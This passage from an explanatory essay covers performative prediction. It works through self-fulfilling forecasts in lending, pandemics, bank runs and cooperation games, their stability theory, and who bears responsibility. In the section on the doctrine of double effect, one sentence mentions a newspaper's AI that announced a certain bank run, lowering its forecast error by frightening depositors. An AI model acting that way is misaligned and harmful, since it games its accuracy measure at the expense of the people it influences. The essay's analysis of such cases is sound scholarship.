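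The lender's cut-off determines which stable outcomes are possible. A prediction of 0.1 is stable only if the cut-off is at least 0.1, because a lower cut-off would trigger the high rate. A prediction of 0.5 is stable only if the cut-off is below 0.5. If the lender moves the cut-off to 0.6, every first estimate leads to 0.1, and if the lender moves it to 0.05, every first estimate leads to 0.5.

However, a lender with records from high-rate years has little reason to try 0.6, because half of the borrowers in those records default.

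### Who controls the levers

The developer and the lender also make other decisions that can determine the outcome, often for unrelated reasons. The borrowers are the same in the last two columns of each row.

| Lever | Who sets it | A setting that leads to fewer defaults | A setting that leads to more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting data | Developer, usually from the lender's records | First estimate of 0.25 | First estimate of 0.35 |
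| Retraining schedule | Developer, or the lender by contract | Use the latest year's records | Use all four years' records |
| Model class | Developer | Separate figures for two groups | One figure for everybody |
| Loss | Developer, perhaps to the lender's specification | Equal weight on all errors | Fourfold weight on errors about defaulters |
| Cut-off | Lender, within any legal limits | 0.6 | 0.05 |

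The retraining schedule can affect which outcome is reached. For example, the lender might have charged high rates for three years and then offered everyone the low rate for a year as a promotion. A developer who retrains on only the latest year gets 0.1, and the low rate continues. A developer who pools all four years, with equal numbers of loans in each, gets 0.4, so the lender goes back to the high rate and later retraining moves the figure towards 0.5. Pooling is usually the more cautious statistical practice because it uses more data.

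The model class, which is the set of models the developer allows training to consider, can affect which outcomes are stable. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 borrowers each have a 70% chance of defaulting at either rate, while the other 600 respond to the rate as before. If the model can give only one figure for everybody, the low-rate outcome is not stable, because 340 borrowers would default at the low rate and a prediction of 0.34 triggers the high rate. The model settles at 0.58, with 580 defaults. A model that can tell the two groups apart could predict 0.7 for the first and 0.1 for the second, with 340 defaults in all, but it would reach this outcome only if its first estimate for the second group were low enough.

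A lender may also want the loss to reflect its costs, since an unexpected default usually costs more than a lost customer. Suppose the developer weights squared errors about defaulters four times as heavily as other errors. When 10% of borrowers default, the prediction that minimizes this loss is 0.31, which is just high enough to trigger the high interest rate. Half of the borrowers then default, and the model settles at a prediction of 0.8. This prediction no longer matches the default rate, but the model is stable as Perdomo and colleagues define it, because retraining with the same loss produces the same model.

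### When there is only one stable model

With weak influence and a suitable loss, the starting data stop mattering. Perdomo and colleagues proved this by comparing what happens to two different models. Let *G*(θ) be the model that a developer gets by retraining on the data θ produced. With ε standing as before for the strength of the model's influence, and β and γ for the smoothness and curvature of the loss,

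$$\|G(\theta) - G(\theta')\| \le \rho\,\|\theta - \theta'\|, \qquad \rho = \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}$$

If ρ is 0.5, each round of retraining at least halves the distance between two developers' models, and after ten rounds less than a thousandth of it remains. There cannot be two different stable models, because retraining would leave the distance between them unchanged instead of halving it. The lending case breaks this condition at the cut-off, where retraining turns predictions of 0.30 and 0.31, which are 0.01 apart, into 0.1 and 0.5, which are 0.4 apart.

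The proof also requires the loss to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere. A small change in the data then moves the best model only slightly. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where the loss is a straight line instead. The best model lies at one end of the permitted range, from −1 to 1, and an arbitrarily small influence on the data can flip it to the other end. The only stable model is 0, but retraining from any other model alternates between 1 and −1 forever.

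If *R* is continuous and the loss is convex, at least one stable model exists within a bounded range, however strong the influence, and there may be several.

Morris and Shin (2001), in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, argue that economists find multiple outcomes too easily. Many models of bank runs assume that depositors know exactly what the others will do. If each depositor instead has slightly different, noisy information, self-fulfilling beliefs can lead to a single outcome that depends on the bank's actual condition. This is a good reason to doubt some claims that the same bank could have either suffered or avoided a run. The argument is weaker for a widely read forecast, because Morris and Shin also find that public information has a disproportionate effect on the outcome. It doesn't apply to the lending case, where one lender sets everybody's rate and borrowers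 don't need to guess what other borrowers will do.

If a predictor has only one stable outcome, its developer can fairly say that the first estimate did not determine that outcome, but other factors might have. With a cut-off of 0.05, the lending case has one stable outcome, in which half of the borrowers default.

### When there is none, or nobody can find it

In the Covid example, infections are low if the forecast is above one half and high otherwise. Perdomo and colleagues use the same structure to show that a stable model may not exist. A forecast of 1 leads to low infections, so retraining on the latest outcome gives 0. A forecast of 0 leads to high infections, so the next forecast is 1, and the forecasts alternate forever. The lending case also has a jump, but there *R* jumps upwards as the prediction rises, and a function that only rises cannot jump from above the diagonal to below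 it.

A stable model may exist even if nobody has a practical way to find it. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once ρ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. The result holds even for squared error and data that shift linearly as the model changes.

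The proof recasts other hard problems as retraining problems. With a suitable loss, the best model for a given set of data is the average of those data. If that average is some function *g* of the current model, then a stable model is one that *g* leaves unchanged. Since *g* could be almost anything, a fast method for finding stable models would also solve a large family of difficult fixed-point problems. Anagnostides and colleagues add that if a method learns about the world only by retraining, the number of rounds it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

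These are worst cases with many parameters. In the lending case, the developer publishes one figure, and anybody who knew *R* could quickly check every possible value. But with a large model that strongly influences outcomes, a developer may be unable to list the stable outcomes, and which one is reached may depend on the search method.

Adding a penalty that increases the curvature of the loss can bring ρ below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. For example, if the lending developer adds the square of the published figure to the loss, the best prediction becomes half of the observed default rate. Records from high-rate years then give a prediction of 0.25, the lender switches to the low rate, and the model settles at 0.05. This removes the bad outcome, but the prediction is now inaccurate, since 10% of the borrowers default.

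### Restoring stability by mixing models

Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by having the developer retrain repeatedly, keep every version, and pick one at random for each prediction. This mixture of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower average error on the data the mixture produces.

The proof relies on regret, which is the total error of a sequence of models minus the total error of the best single model in hindsight. Many standard training methods keep regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, even against an opponent like the one in Perdomo's calibration proof, and so also against a population that reacts to predictions. For a single figure scored by squared error, and retraining on all past data, the bound works out as

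$$\text{average gap} \le \frac{\ln T + 1}{T}$$

where *T* is the number of rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the mixture's expected error is within 0.008 of what the best single figure could achieve on the same data.

In the Covid example, suppose the forecaster starts at 0 and then always publishes the average of all past outcomes. The forecasts are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and so on, approaching one half. Their average squared error approaches 0.25, whereas a forecaster who uses only the latest outcome is completely wrong every time. But although the forecasts settle, infections still alternate between high and low, just as they do when the forecaster uses only the latest outcome.

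Mixing also makes it harder to say which outcome the predictor should produce. Suppose the lending developer publishes 0.1 in a randomly chosen half of all periods and 0.5 in the rest. The average error is 0.17, midway between 0.09 and 0.25. The best single figure for the combined records is 0.3, with an error of 0.21, so nothing has a lower error than the mixture, which is therefore stable. Mixtures in every other proportion are stable too. Mixing therefore adds to the two stable default rates, 10% and 50%, a stable mixture for every average rate in between.

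Kakade and Foster (2008), in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, study games in which players choose their actions using a calibrated public prediction. They prove that the predictions are frequently close to some Nash equilibrium. But when a game has several equilibria, as when two drivers decide which side of the road to use, calibration does not determine which one the players approach.

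Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to populations whose behaviour depends on every model deployed so far, as when listeners' tastes reflect years of music recommendations. A sequence of models can then be stable in hindsight, but the order in which the developer deployed them may have helped shape what people now like.

### What evidence cannot settle

As with the founder's startup, the lending developer could learn *R* exactly and still not know which figure to publish. More data would only confirm that 0.1 and 0.5 would each come true if published, so the developer could publish either one truthfully. The choice therefore depends on a preference, a rule or what the records happen to contain.

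The philosopher David Velleman described a similar freedom in people's beliefs about their own actions. Holton explains in his lecture notes *Free Will XV* that Velleman takes an intention to be a belief that one will do something because one has that belief. Someone may therefore be able to affirm either of two incompatible propositions and be right either way. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (2016) gives the example of Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading. Her evidence does not compel either decision.

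Tamsin determines which outcome is reached by deciding what she would rather do, and her choice affects her own evening. In the lending case, a first estimate can determine the outcome without anybody choosing it, and the consequences fall on borrowers.

The old records are evidence for 0.5 to an outsider, but not to the developer. An investor thinking of buying the loans would be right to expect half of them to fail, because the developer has published 0.5 for years. But that expectation depends on a guess about what the developer will publish next, and the developer can't use that guess as a reason to publish it. Similarly, Tamsin's flatmate may have good evidence that she will stay up, but that gives Tamsin no reason to stay up.

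Some philosophers deny that ordinary rules of evidence apply to self-fulfilling beliefs, because those rules are about tracking facts that don't depend on the belief. If they are right, the developer was not irrational to publish 0.5, but the evidence still did not require that number.

Another philosopher, Hilary Greaves, asked whether a theory of rational choice could settle such cases by treating accuracy as the goal. In one of her examples, a man is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed, so any degree of confidence is correct. A rule that counts how a belief affects its own accuracy favours certainty of either success or failure, because both make the outcome fully predictable.

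That rule goes wrong in another of Greaves's examples. Emily can plainly see a child in front of her, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out. If she is certain that there is one, each of the ten will come out with a probability of one half. Believing that the child is there gives her an expected squared error of 2.5, a quarter for each child in the summerhouse. Denying it gives her an error of only 1, because she can then be certain about the other ten. Under the rule, she should therefore deny what she sees.

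Konek and Levinstein reply in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* that beliefs should fit the world, not make the world fit them. We should therefore judge Emily's beliefs against the world as it is, not by what they bring about. This rule is close to training a predictor on fixed data, and it gives the right answer for Emily. But it favours no belief for the man at the chasm, since each degree of confidence fits the chance of success that goes with it. Unlike the first rule, it avoids recommending false beliefs, but it cannot choose between correct ones.

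### Whether an unchosen default is anybody's choice

The developer could accept all this and answer that nobody picked 0.5. The first estimate came from old records, the lender had copied its cut-off from a competitor, and everything after that was automatic. If so, it is true that nobody compared the two outcomes and chose the worse one.

The first estimate helped to determine which stable outcome was reached. If it had been 0.25, the same borrowers would have ended up with a default rate of 10%, so we can't conclude that the evidence alone determined the outcome. Retraining also has to start from some model or some records. If the developer doesn't specify a starting point, the software uses one that an engineer chose or left to a random number generator.

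How far the default was unchosen also depends on what people knew. Suppose that on Monday an analyst shows the developer the results of a trial in which only 10% of borrowers defaulted at the low rate. On Tuesday the developer retrains on the old records and publishes 0.5 again. The code, the data and the figure are the same as the week before, but the developer now knows of another accurate figure and could publish it. Continuing with 0.5 has become a choice in the ordinary sense, even though nothing about the predictor has changed. (Whether the developer must answer for that choice is a further question.)

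The reply is more convincing when nobody could have changed the outcome alone. In the simple lending case, the developer could change it by publishing 0.1, and the lender could change it by moving the cut-off to 0.6. In the market of a hundred lenders, if each built its own model, no lender could change the outcome alone, although an agreement among the lenders or a regulator's rule still could.

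## Proposed ways for a predictor to stay neutral

A developer can accept that predictions change outcomes, and that evidence may not determine which prediction to publish, but still try to let someone else choose the outcome. Philosophers of science worked out several ways to do this in a dispute about pandemic models.

On March 16, 2020, a team at Imperial College London published projections of how Covid-19 would spread in Britain. One graph showed demand for critical care beds rising far above the number available, even with mitigation measures. The government immediately changed its strategy and adopted almost all of the team's recommendations within days. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) argues that the model changed the epidemic by shaping scientific advice, government policy and perhaps the caution of ordinary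 people. The paper suggests that such influence can count in a model's favour, even if it makes its forecasts less accurate.

### Conditional projections

In *Scientific Models and Decision Making*, the philosophers Winsberg and Harvard distinguish predictions of the actual weather from projections of the climate at different levels of carbon dioxide emissions. A projection has the form "if you do X, Y will follow". Ortmann describes how they applied this distinction to the pandemic in a 2022 paper. Social distancing has drawbacks as well as benefits, and reasonable people disagree about whether it is worthwhile. Winsberg and Harvard want modellers to supply projections and let others weigh them. They argue that a modeller who publishes an unlikely worst case to frighten people into staying at home has made the decision for them. Winsberg adds that such a model would be circular, because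 people need models to find out which behaviour is best and this one would be built on an assumed answer.

Projections work well in the lending case. The developer could report that 10% of the borrowers would default at the low interest rate and 50% at the high rate, instead of publishing a single default risk. Both statements are true whatever the lender does, and the lender controls the rate.

Conditional projections work less well in a bank run. In Ortmann's example, an economist truthfully announces that a bank will fail if 10% of its customers withdraw their money. A patient whose doctor recommends exercise can decide to exercise, but no customer can decide whether 10% of customers will withdraw. Each has to guess what the others will do, and the announcement affects those guesses. If it makes people nervous enough, withdrawals by only 5% might start a run, and the projection would no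 longer be correct.

The economist could avoid this by privately telling a regulator who can guarantee the deposits what would happen with and without a guarantee. A projection leaves the choice to its audience only if the audience can make that choice.

Pandemic projections fall somewhere in between. A government can restrict gatherings, but it can't control exactly how people respond. For much of the pandemic, Germany allowed a household to meet only one other person at a time. As van Basshuysen and colleagues point out, somebody could follow that rule by seeing a different friend every night or the same one each time. What people do depends partly on how serious they think the threat is, and so partly on published projections. The Imperial College model's results were especially sensitive to its figure for how much social distancing reduces contacts. Publishing the projected effect of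 social distancing could therefore change that effect.

Advisers may also lack time to set out the options. In early March 2020, Britain's scientific advisers listed possible measures without recommending any, but by March 18 they were calling for immediate school closures. Van Basshuysen and colleagues take this account from the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who considers such direct advice appropriate in a fast-moving crisis.

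### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

A modeller who wants to publish a single forecast can instead try endogenisation, which means including people's reaction to the forecast in the model. Grunberg and Modigliani's economist did this by forecasting a wheat price of $10, which came true once farmers had reacted to it. Van Basshuysen and colleagues regard endogenisation as less problematic than building a model to influence people, but warn that reactions are hard to anticipate and change over time, for example as people tire of social distancing.

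Donal Khosrowi objected in a 2023 paper, which Ortmann discusses, that a modeller who picks the forecast that will come true also picks the outcome that goes with it. Choosing that outcome because it makes the forecast accurate still means preferring it to the others.

Zezulka and Genin's *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* gives a medical example of how harmful that preference could be. A model based on data from Pittsburgh found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was because doctors had been sending the patients with asthma straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to admit, they would have sent these patients home, and more of them would have died than the model predicted.

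Suppose a modeller tries to correct this by endogenisation. Say that 5% of asthma patients die if doctors admit them and 25% die if doctors send them home. Doctors admit a larger share as the predicted risk rises, and that share is five times the predicted risk, so they admit everybody at 20%. The death rate after publishing a risk of *p* is then

$$R(p) = 0.25 - 0.20 \times 5p = 0.25 - p$$

The only forecast that comes true is 12.5%. Doctors then admit five of every eight patients, and 125 out of 1,000 die. If the modeller had published 20%, doctors would have admitted everybody and only 50 would have died, but the forecast would have been wrong. Endogenisation gives an accurate forecast, but 75 more patients die than under the 20% forecast.

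Ortmann also fears an endless regress, in which people react to the corrected forecast and the modeller has to correct it again. In theory a forecast like 12.5% ends the regress, because it already accounts for how people react to it, but if the modeller misjudged how doctors respond, the forecast would be wrong again.

### Keeping the modeller's preferences out

Khosrowi proposed a principle called orthogonality, which requires modellers to make choices they would still make if they changed their minds about which social outcome was desirable. For example, an epidemiologist who came to favour milder restrictions should not start choosing different assumptions about the virus. Khosrowi suggests designing institutions that keep modelling separate from the choice between outcomes, which would be left to people with the authority to make it. According to Ortmann, Khosrowi concedes that this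 is more an aspiration than a solution.

Orthogonality rules out deliberate bias, but a modeller can satisfy it by never thinking about outcomes. A lending developer who publishes 0.5 because the old records contain it would publish the same number whatever they thought about defaults. Ortmann objects that a modeller who expects a forecast to have an effect but ignores that effect misrepresents the situation. Putting accuracy ahead of people's welfare is also a debatable value judgement.

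This objection is much weaker if somebody with authority chooses the outcome. A regulator could instruct developers to publish the lowest default risk that would come true if published. A developer who privately preferred high interest rates would still publish 0.1, which satisfies orthogonality and leads to fewer defaults. But the regulator has then chosen the outcome, so the principle works only where someone has the authority to choose and knows that there is a choice.

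Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggested that modellers should ignore a model's effects when they build, select or release it. In their words, "there should be no wishful modelling", although people may praise or criticise a model for its effects afterwards. Their own main example does not fit this rule. They compare modellers to a doctor who tells a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years if he goes on smoking, drinking and avoiding exercise. As Ortmann notes, the doctor chooses her words partly because she expects them to help him change. In *Austinian model evaluation* (2023), van Basshuysen accepts that influencing the world can be a legitimate purpose for some models, such as those economists use to design auctions. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and *Performativity Untangled* (2026) still contrasts this view with Winsberg and Harvard's.

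Judging a model's effects only afterwards is especially difficult when the developer retrains it every year. Suppose a review finds that last year's credit score caused 400 extra defaults per thousand borrowers. The developer reads the review before releasing this year's score, and so knows in advance that the new score might also cause defaults.

### Saying nothing

A developer could also decline to publish, though silence can influence events too. If an economist suspects that a bank is in trouble and nobody is waiting for her opinion, keeping quiet probably changes nothing. But if a central bank has published a report on the banks every month for years, cancelling one could cause alarm. If epidemiologists had published nothing in March 2020, the government would have decided with less information, and the epidemic might well have taken a different course.

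Ortmann uses silence in a broader argument that scientists have no neutral option once a model is already influencing what it describes. The main example is the tragedy of the commons, a model from game theory. Applied to climate change, it implies that each country does better by emitting more, whatever other countries do, so all of them emit too much. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expressed high confidence that climate change is a problem of this kind. The philosopher Matthew Kopec suggested in 2017 that governments which believe this may give up on cooperation and so make the model true. Ortmann's argument about such cases runs as follows:

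1. Scientists can keep using the model, say nothing, or replace it with another model.
2. Each of these options affects what happens, in a way that changes how well the original model fits.
3. Each option is paternalistic, because it involves making a decision that affects other people's well-being without their consent.
4. Scientists have to take one of these options, so at least one of them is justified.
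5. Therefore paternalism is justified in such cases.

Premise 1 leaves out disclosure, in which scientists keep the model and add that governments may make it true by believing it. Ortmann excludes this option because a summary for policymakers has no room for an elaborate account of its own effects, and because a disclosure that explained those effects would amount to a replacement model. Lack of space is a weak reason, because one sentence would often be enough. For example, a developer who publishes a default risk of 0.5 could add that the risk would be 0.1 at the low interest rate.

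If disclosure counts as replacing the model, premise 3 is hard to defend. Ortmann argues elsewhere in the paper that doctors and auction designers are not usually paternalistic when they try to change behaviour, because they do so openly and with a mandate. Scientists who replaced a model openly, at a government's request, would be in much the same position. Ortmann can fairly reply that disclosure is not consent, since telling the lender about both default rates, for example, gives the borrowers no say.

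Ortmann also uses the word "paternalist" too broadly. The paper defines paternalism as making decisions for other people, without their consent, to increase their supposed well-being. Scientists who keep the commons model because it is simple are not trying to improve anybody's well-being, and neither is a developer who republishes 0.5 out of habit. They may be careless, but if carelessness about other people counts as paternalism, so does almost any decision that affects others.

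Premise 2 is easier to defend, although Ortmann admits that silence is not strictly performative under the paper's definition, which covers only models, theories and predictions. The premise also depends on the model having an effect. Ortmann finds Kopec's case convincing, but nobody has run a comparison that would show how much the commons model has changed climate policy.

Premise 4 is plausible unless some situations leave people with only wrong options, but it doesn't identify which option is justified. Even without the word "paternalism", the argument supports a weaker conclusion, close to Law and Urry's "no innocence". Once a prediction is affecting outcomes, continuing, changing or stopping it will probably affect them too. A developer can therefore be impartial between outcomes but can't avoid influencing them.

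### A game in which accuracy does harm

A developer who can't avoid having an influence might decide to aim only for accuracy. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis et al.) studies how this affects a group whose members depend on one another. It uses the collective risk dilemma, a game that resembles efforts to contain a pandemic or limit climate change.

In one example, 20 people start with $1 each and can pay 20 cents towards preventing a disaster. If at least ten people pay, the disaster doesn't happen. If fewer pay, there is a 40% chance that everybody loses their dollar. Paying is worthwhile for a selfish person only if exactly nine others pay, because that person's 20 cents then removes a 40% risk of losing $1. With any other number, paying doesn't change the risk.

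A predictor announces who will pay. Everyone believes the announcement and does what is best for themselves, assuming the others will act as predicted. The developer then retrains the predictor on what people did, so it next predicts that each person will do the same.

| People predicted to pay at first | People who pay in round 1 | People who pay in round 2 and afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
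| 9 | 11 | 0 |
| Any other number | 0 | 0 |

If the predictor names ten people, each of them sees nine others on the list and pays, while the rest see ten and don't pay. If it names nine, each of the other eleven people sees exactly nine names and pays, while the nine see only eight others and don't. The next prediction names those eleven, so everyone sees at least ten others on the list. Nobody's payment seems necessary, so nobody pays. From then on, the predictor correctly announces that nobody will pay.

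A prediction that ten people will pay and a prediction that nobody will pay are both perfectly accurate. The group keeps $18 if ten people pay and can expect to keep $12 if nobody does. If every first prediction from 0 to 20 is equally likely, retraining leads to the worse outcome in 20 cases out of 21. Góis and colleagues prove that when everybody belongs to one group, the chance of avoiding that outcome is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the group. With 200 people and the same assumption about first predictions, the chance of avoiding it is 1 in 201.

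They also ran simulations in which 20 people formed a network and each person's group consisted of themselves and their neighbours. Here people didn't believe the predictor automatically. After each round, they compared how well the prediction and their own expectation had anticipated what their neighbours did. Let τ be the probability that a person gives to the predictor being the better guide, and let *L* be the probability that each guide gave to what actually happened. The updated trust is

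$$\tau' = \frac{\tau L_{\text{predictor}}}{\tau L_{\text{predictor}} + (1-\tau) L_{\text{own}}}$$

In the simulations, people began with a trust of 0.5 in the predictor and expected each neighbour to pay with a probability of 0.8. Suppose somebody has one neighbour, the predictor gives a probability of 0.1 that the neighbour will pay, and the neighbour doesn't. The predictor gave this result a probability of 0.9 and the person gave it 0.2, so the person's trust rises to about 0.82 and the pessimistic predictor gains influence over the next round.

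Góis and colleagues trained neural networks as predictors for games of 20 rounds. Those trained for accuracy led to very little cooperation unless a group needed only 20% or 30% of its members to pay. Those trained to help groups succeed produced more cooperation but were less accurate. To train them, the researchers assumed that the developer knew exactly how people made decisions, which real developers rarely do.

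The people in these simulations are more calculating than real people, who may contribute out of habit or a sense of duty. The results therefore don't show how often accurate predictions do harm in practice. In the single group, the harm also comes more from the first prediction and the retraining rule than from accuracy.

Sometimes, however, no accurate prediction leads to a good outcome. In one example, three people stand in a row, and each person's group consists of that person and their neighbours. A group succeeds if at least two thirds of its members pay. The groups at the ends have only two members, who must both pay, so all three groups succeed only if everybody pays. But if the middle person expects both neighbours to pay, that person has no selfish reason to pay too, because the middle group already has enough payers. A prediction that everybody will pay is therefore false, and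 the only accurate prediction is that nobody will. The developer has to give up either accuracy or the good outcome.

### One prediction for each decision

Training a predictor to produce good outcomes has its own dangers, which Zezulka and Genin illustrate with an invented story about Austrian employment offices. Caseworkers in Graz reserve training places for people with a moderate risk of long-term unemployment. Modellers decide, without asking anybody, that more women should receive training, so they start labelling more unemployed women there as moderate risks. This works until the caseworkers notice that the scores have shifted. They suspect that the scores are too low and begin to reserve places for people labelled low-risk, who are more often men. The modellers have lost the caseworkers' trust and made their goal harder to achieve.

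Zezulka and Genin propose predicting what would happen under each available decision. Let *Y*<sup>1</sup> be a person's outcome if the decision-maker intervenes and *Y*<sup>0</sup> the outcome if not, and let *D* be 1 if the decision-maker intervenes and 0 otherwise. An ordinary prediction estimates

$$Y = Y^1 D + Y^0 (1 - D)$$

A prediction such as "this worker is at high risk" is ambiguous because it combines the effect of a decision with a guess about what that decision will be. It could mean that the worker will probably stay unemployed without help, which is a reason to offer training, or that the worker will stay unemployed whatever anyone does, which is a reason not to.

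Reporting both outcomes removes the ambiguity. In the pneumonia example, doctors would learn that 5% of asthma patients die if admitted and 25% if sent home, so they would have no reason to rely on the 12.5% figure. The lending developer would no longer have to choose between 0.1 and 0.5 and would instead report both, each with the interest rate that produces it.

The proposal resembles Winsberg and Harvard's, but it concerns decisions about individuals, where the person who reads the prediction usually controls the condition it depends on. It still requires that reporting the figures doesn't change them. Zezulka and Genin consider this realistic if the person who decides on the treatment does not also provide it, and if the people concerned either don't see the figures or hear them from someone who explains them carefully. The requirement could fail if doctors became complacent about a patient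 with a good prognosis, or if a patient overheard a bad one and responded less well to treatment. It would also fail for a published forecast of a bank run.

The figures may also be hard to estimate because, as in the lending case, the records may cover only one of the possible decisions. Statistical methods can sometimes fill such gaps by comparing similar people who were treated differently, but only if the data include such people and the comparison accounts for the other differences between them.

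Good estimates, where they exist, can help people with different values agree on a policy. Some policymakers want to give training to the unemployed people at highest risk, others to those it will help most. Zezulka and Genin's earlier study of Swiss records found that training tended to help high-risk workers more. Giving them priority would have narrowed the gap between men's and women's job prospects without increasing overall unemployment, so both sides could have supported it. Neither a list of the neediest workers nor a list of those who would benefit most would have shown this. The same pattern doesn't always appear in other data, and when it doesn't, policymakers have to decide whose interests come first.

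Similar predictions can lead to opposite decisions. Genin and Zezulka report in *Prediction, Projection and Performativity* that in Belgium, jobseekers at high risk of long-term unemployment receive priority. An Austrian scheme instead concentrated support on people with middling prospects and offered only limited help to those with the best and worst.

Modellers also make value choices when they decide which interventions to compare and which outcomes to measure. Suppose a woman can't move for work because she looks after a relative. Predictions of her chances of finding work with and without job training won't show whether paying for a carer would have helped her more. A developer who reports default rates at two interest rates leaves out every other interest rate, as well as what borrowers gave up to repay.

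## Who answers for the outcome

A developer who reports the default rate at each interest rate lets the lender choose the outcome. If the developer publishes only the prediction of 0.5, somebody may have to answer for the 400 extra defaults per thousand borrowers by explaining them, changing the system or paying compensation.

In the simplest sense, a person causes an outcome if it would not have happened had they acted differently. They intend it if it is their goal or their chosen means to a goal. They foresee it if they expect it, and they control it if they can prevent it without anyone else's agreement. A duty to take care about the outcome can come from a law, a contract, a job or power over other people.

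Causing an outcome, foreseeing it and controlling it are different things. A pollster with an unlucky sample can cause an election result without foreseeing it, and a meteorologist foresees storms without controlling them. People usually answer for harm they intended, but they usually answer for unintended harm only if they could have foreseen and prevented it and had a duty to do so.

| | Developer | Lender | Borrowers | Regulator |
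|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused the extra defaults | Yes, by publishing 0.5 | Yes, by charging the high rate | Partly, by missing payments | Only by failing to act |
| Intended them | No | No | No | No |
| Could have foreseen them | Yes, with a small trial | Yes, with a small trial | Rarely | Yes, by requiring a trial |
| Could have prevented them | Yes, by publishing 0.1 | Yes, by raising the cut-off to 0.6 | Rarely | Yes, by capping the rate |
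| Had a duty to prevent them | Disputed | Usually some, under lending law | Only to repay if they could | Depends on its legal powers |

Shares of responsibility don't have to add up to 100%. The developer and the lender could each have prevented all 400 extra defaults, so each may be fully answerable for them.

In van Basshuysen's account of scientific predictions, a scientist's duty covers harmful effects that the scientist could anticipate, as well as accuracy. A developer could still say that its only duty is to give the lender an accurate figure. Ian Hacking thought that people react to being classified too unpredictably for anyone to anticipate the effects, but Marion Godman and Caterina Marchionni replied in 2022 that such claims are exaggerated. In the lending case, a trial with 100 borrowers would have been enough to anticipate the effect. Developers of hospital models have had a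 published warning since 2025, when van Amsterdam and colleagues described the radiotherapy case.

Van Basshuysen also cites an argument by Ortmann and Walter Veit about climate models. They argue that if a model in which countries cooperate and one in which they don't would both be self-fulfilling, scientists should choose the cooperative one. This amounts to a duty to choose the better stable outcome.

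Such a duty is harder to apply when people disagree about which outcome is better. Van Basshuysen suggests that scientists could follow aims with democratic support, or act as representatives whom the public has authorised to make some value judgements. Neither suggestion fits a private credit-scoring company very well, because borrowers have not authorised it to choose for them. That is a reason for a regulator to choose, but it does not excuse the company for continuing with the worse outcome while it waits.

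### The effect was foreseen but not intended

The developer might admit expecting the defaults but say that they were only a side effect. Philosophers call the principle behind this defence the doctrine of double effect, and usually trace it to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. In its traditional form, a person may knowingly cause a harm if four conditions hold:

1. The act is permissible in itself, apart from the harm.
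2. The person intends the good effect and not the harm.
3. The harm is not the means of achieving the good effect.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the harm.

The fourth condition is proportionality, to which many philosophers add the requirement that no less harmful way of achieving the good was available. In the standard example, a doctor gives a dying patient enough morphine to relieve severe pain, knowing that it may shorten the patient's life. The doctor may do this if nothing milder would work, but not to treat a headache.

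Training for stability helps the developer with the second and third conditions, because the defaults were not a means to a better score. The newspaper's AI that announced that a bank run was certain would fail the third condition, because it lowered its error by frightening depositors.

The defence fails on proportionality. The good effect is an accurate forecast, and the developer could have achieved that with 400 fewer defaults by publishing 0.1. The lender may earn more at the high rate, but a developer who relies on that is justifying the defaults by the lender's profits, which is a different defence from saying that the model only predicts.

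The defence does hold for a forecaster who warns of a hurricane, knowing that a few people will crash their cars as they leave. The warning saves many more lives, the crashes don't help save anyone, and a milder warning would leave more people in the storm's path. But a forecaster who could prevent most of the crashes by issuing the warning six hours earlier would lose the defence.

The doctrine concerns people's intentions, so it doesn't help a developer to point out that the software has none. Some philosophers also doubt that intentions matter in this way. T. M. Scanlon argued in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that a person's intentions usually bear on how well they made a decision, and much less on whether the act was permissible. If Scanlon is right, the developer has to justify the 400 defaults without appealing to its intentions.

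### Other people acted on the prediction

A developer can also point out that the lender set the interest rate. The lawyers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that we generally stop tracing responsibility backwards when we reach someone's free, deliberate and informed act. If a shop sells a kitchen knife and the customer stabs someone with it, the customer is responsible for the stabbing.

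There is a good moral reason not to hold forecasters answerable for whatever their readers do. Doing so would treat readers as incapable of making up their own minds and would discourage people from publishing unwelcome truths. A pollster can fairly use this defence, since voters are free to ignore the poll.

Borrowers have less choice than voters do. The lender can choose freely but is poorly informed, because the developer supplied a default risk of 0.5 without adding that it applies only at the high rate. The lender also used the score as the developer intended, to set a rate, unlike a customer who buys a knife from a shop and stabs someone.

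English law has long accepted that one person can be held responsible for what others freely do. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), young offenders on a training exercise escaped at night and damaged a yacht while their supervisors slept. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owners a duty of care, even though the offenders had acted deliberately, because the supervisors were responsible for controlling them and damage to nearby boats was an obvious risk if they escaped.

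The defence is much stronger if the developer reports both default rates and the lender reads them but still charges the high interest rate, because the lender then knowingly chooses the outcome with more defaults. But reporting the second figure doesn't strengthen the defence if the developer knows that the lender's software reads only the first, since nobody at the lender will see the second.

### Too many people were involved

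In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands": so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Predictions raise the same difficulty. When a lender uses a model to predict defaults, one team collects the data, another trains the model, a salesperson promises accuracy, and the lender's risk department sets the cut-off. Perhaps none of them knows enough to see that the model has helped cause the defaults it predicts. King and Mertens observe in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* that it is difficult to fault a true prediction, so an accurate record also gives these people little reason to investigate.

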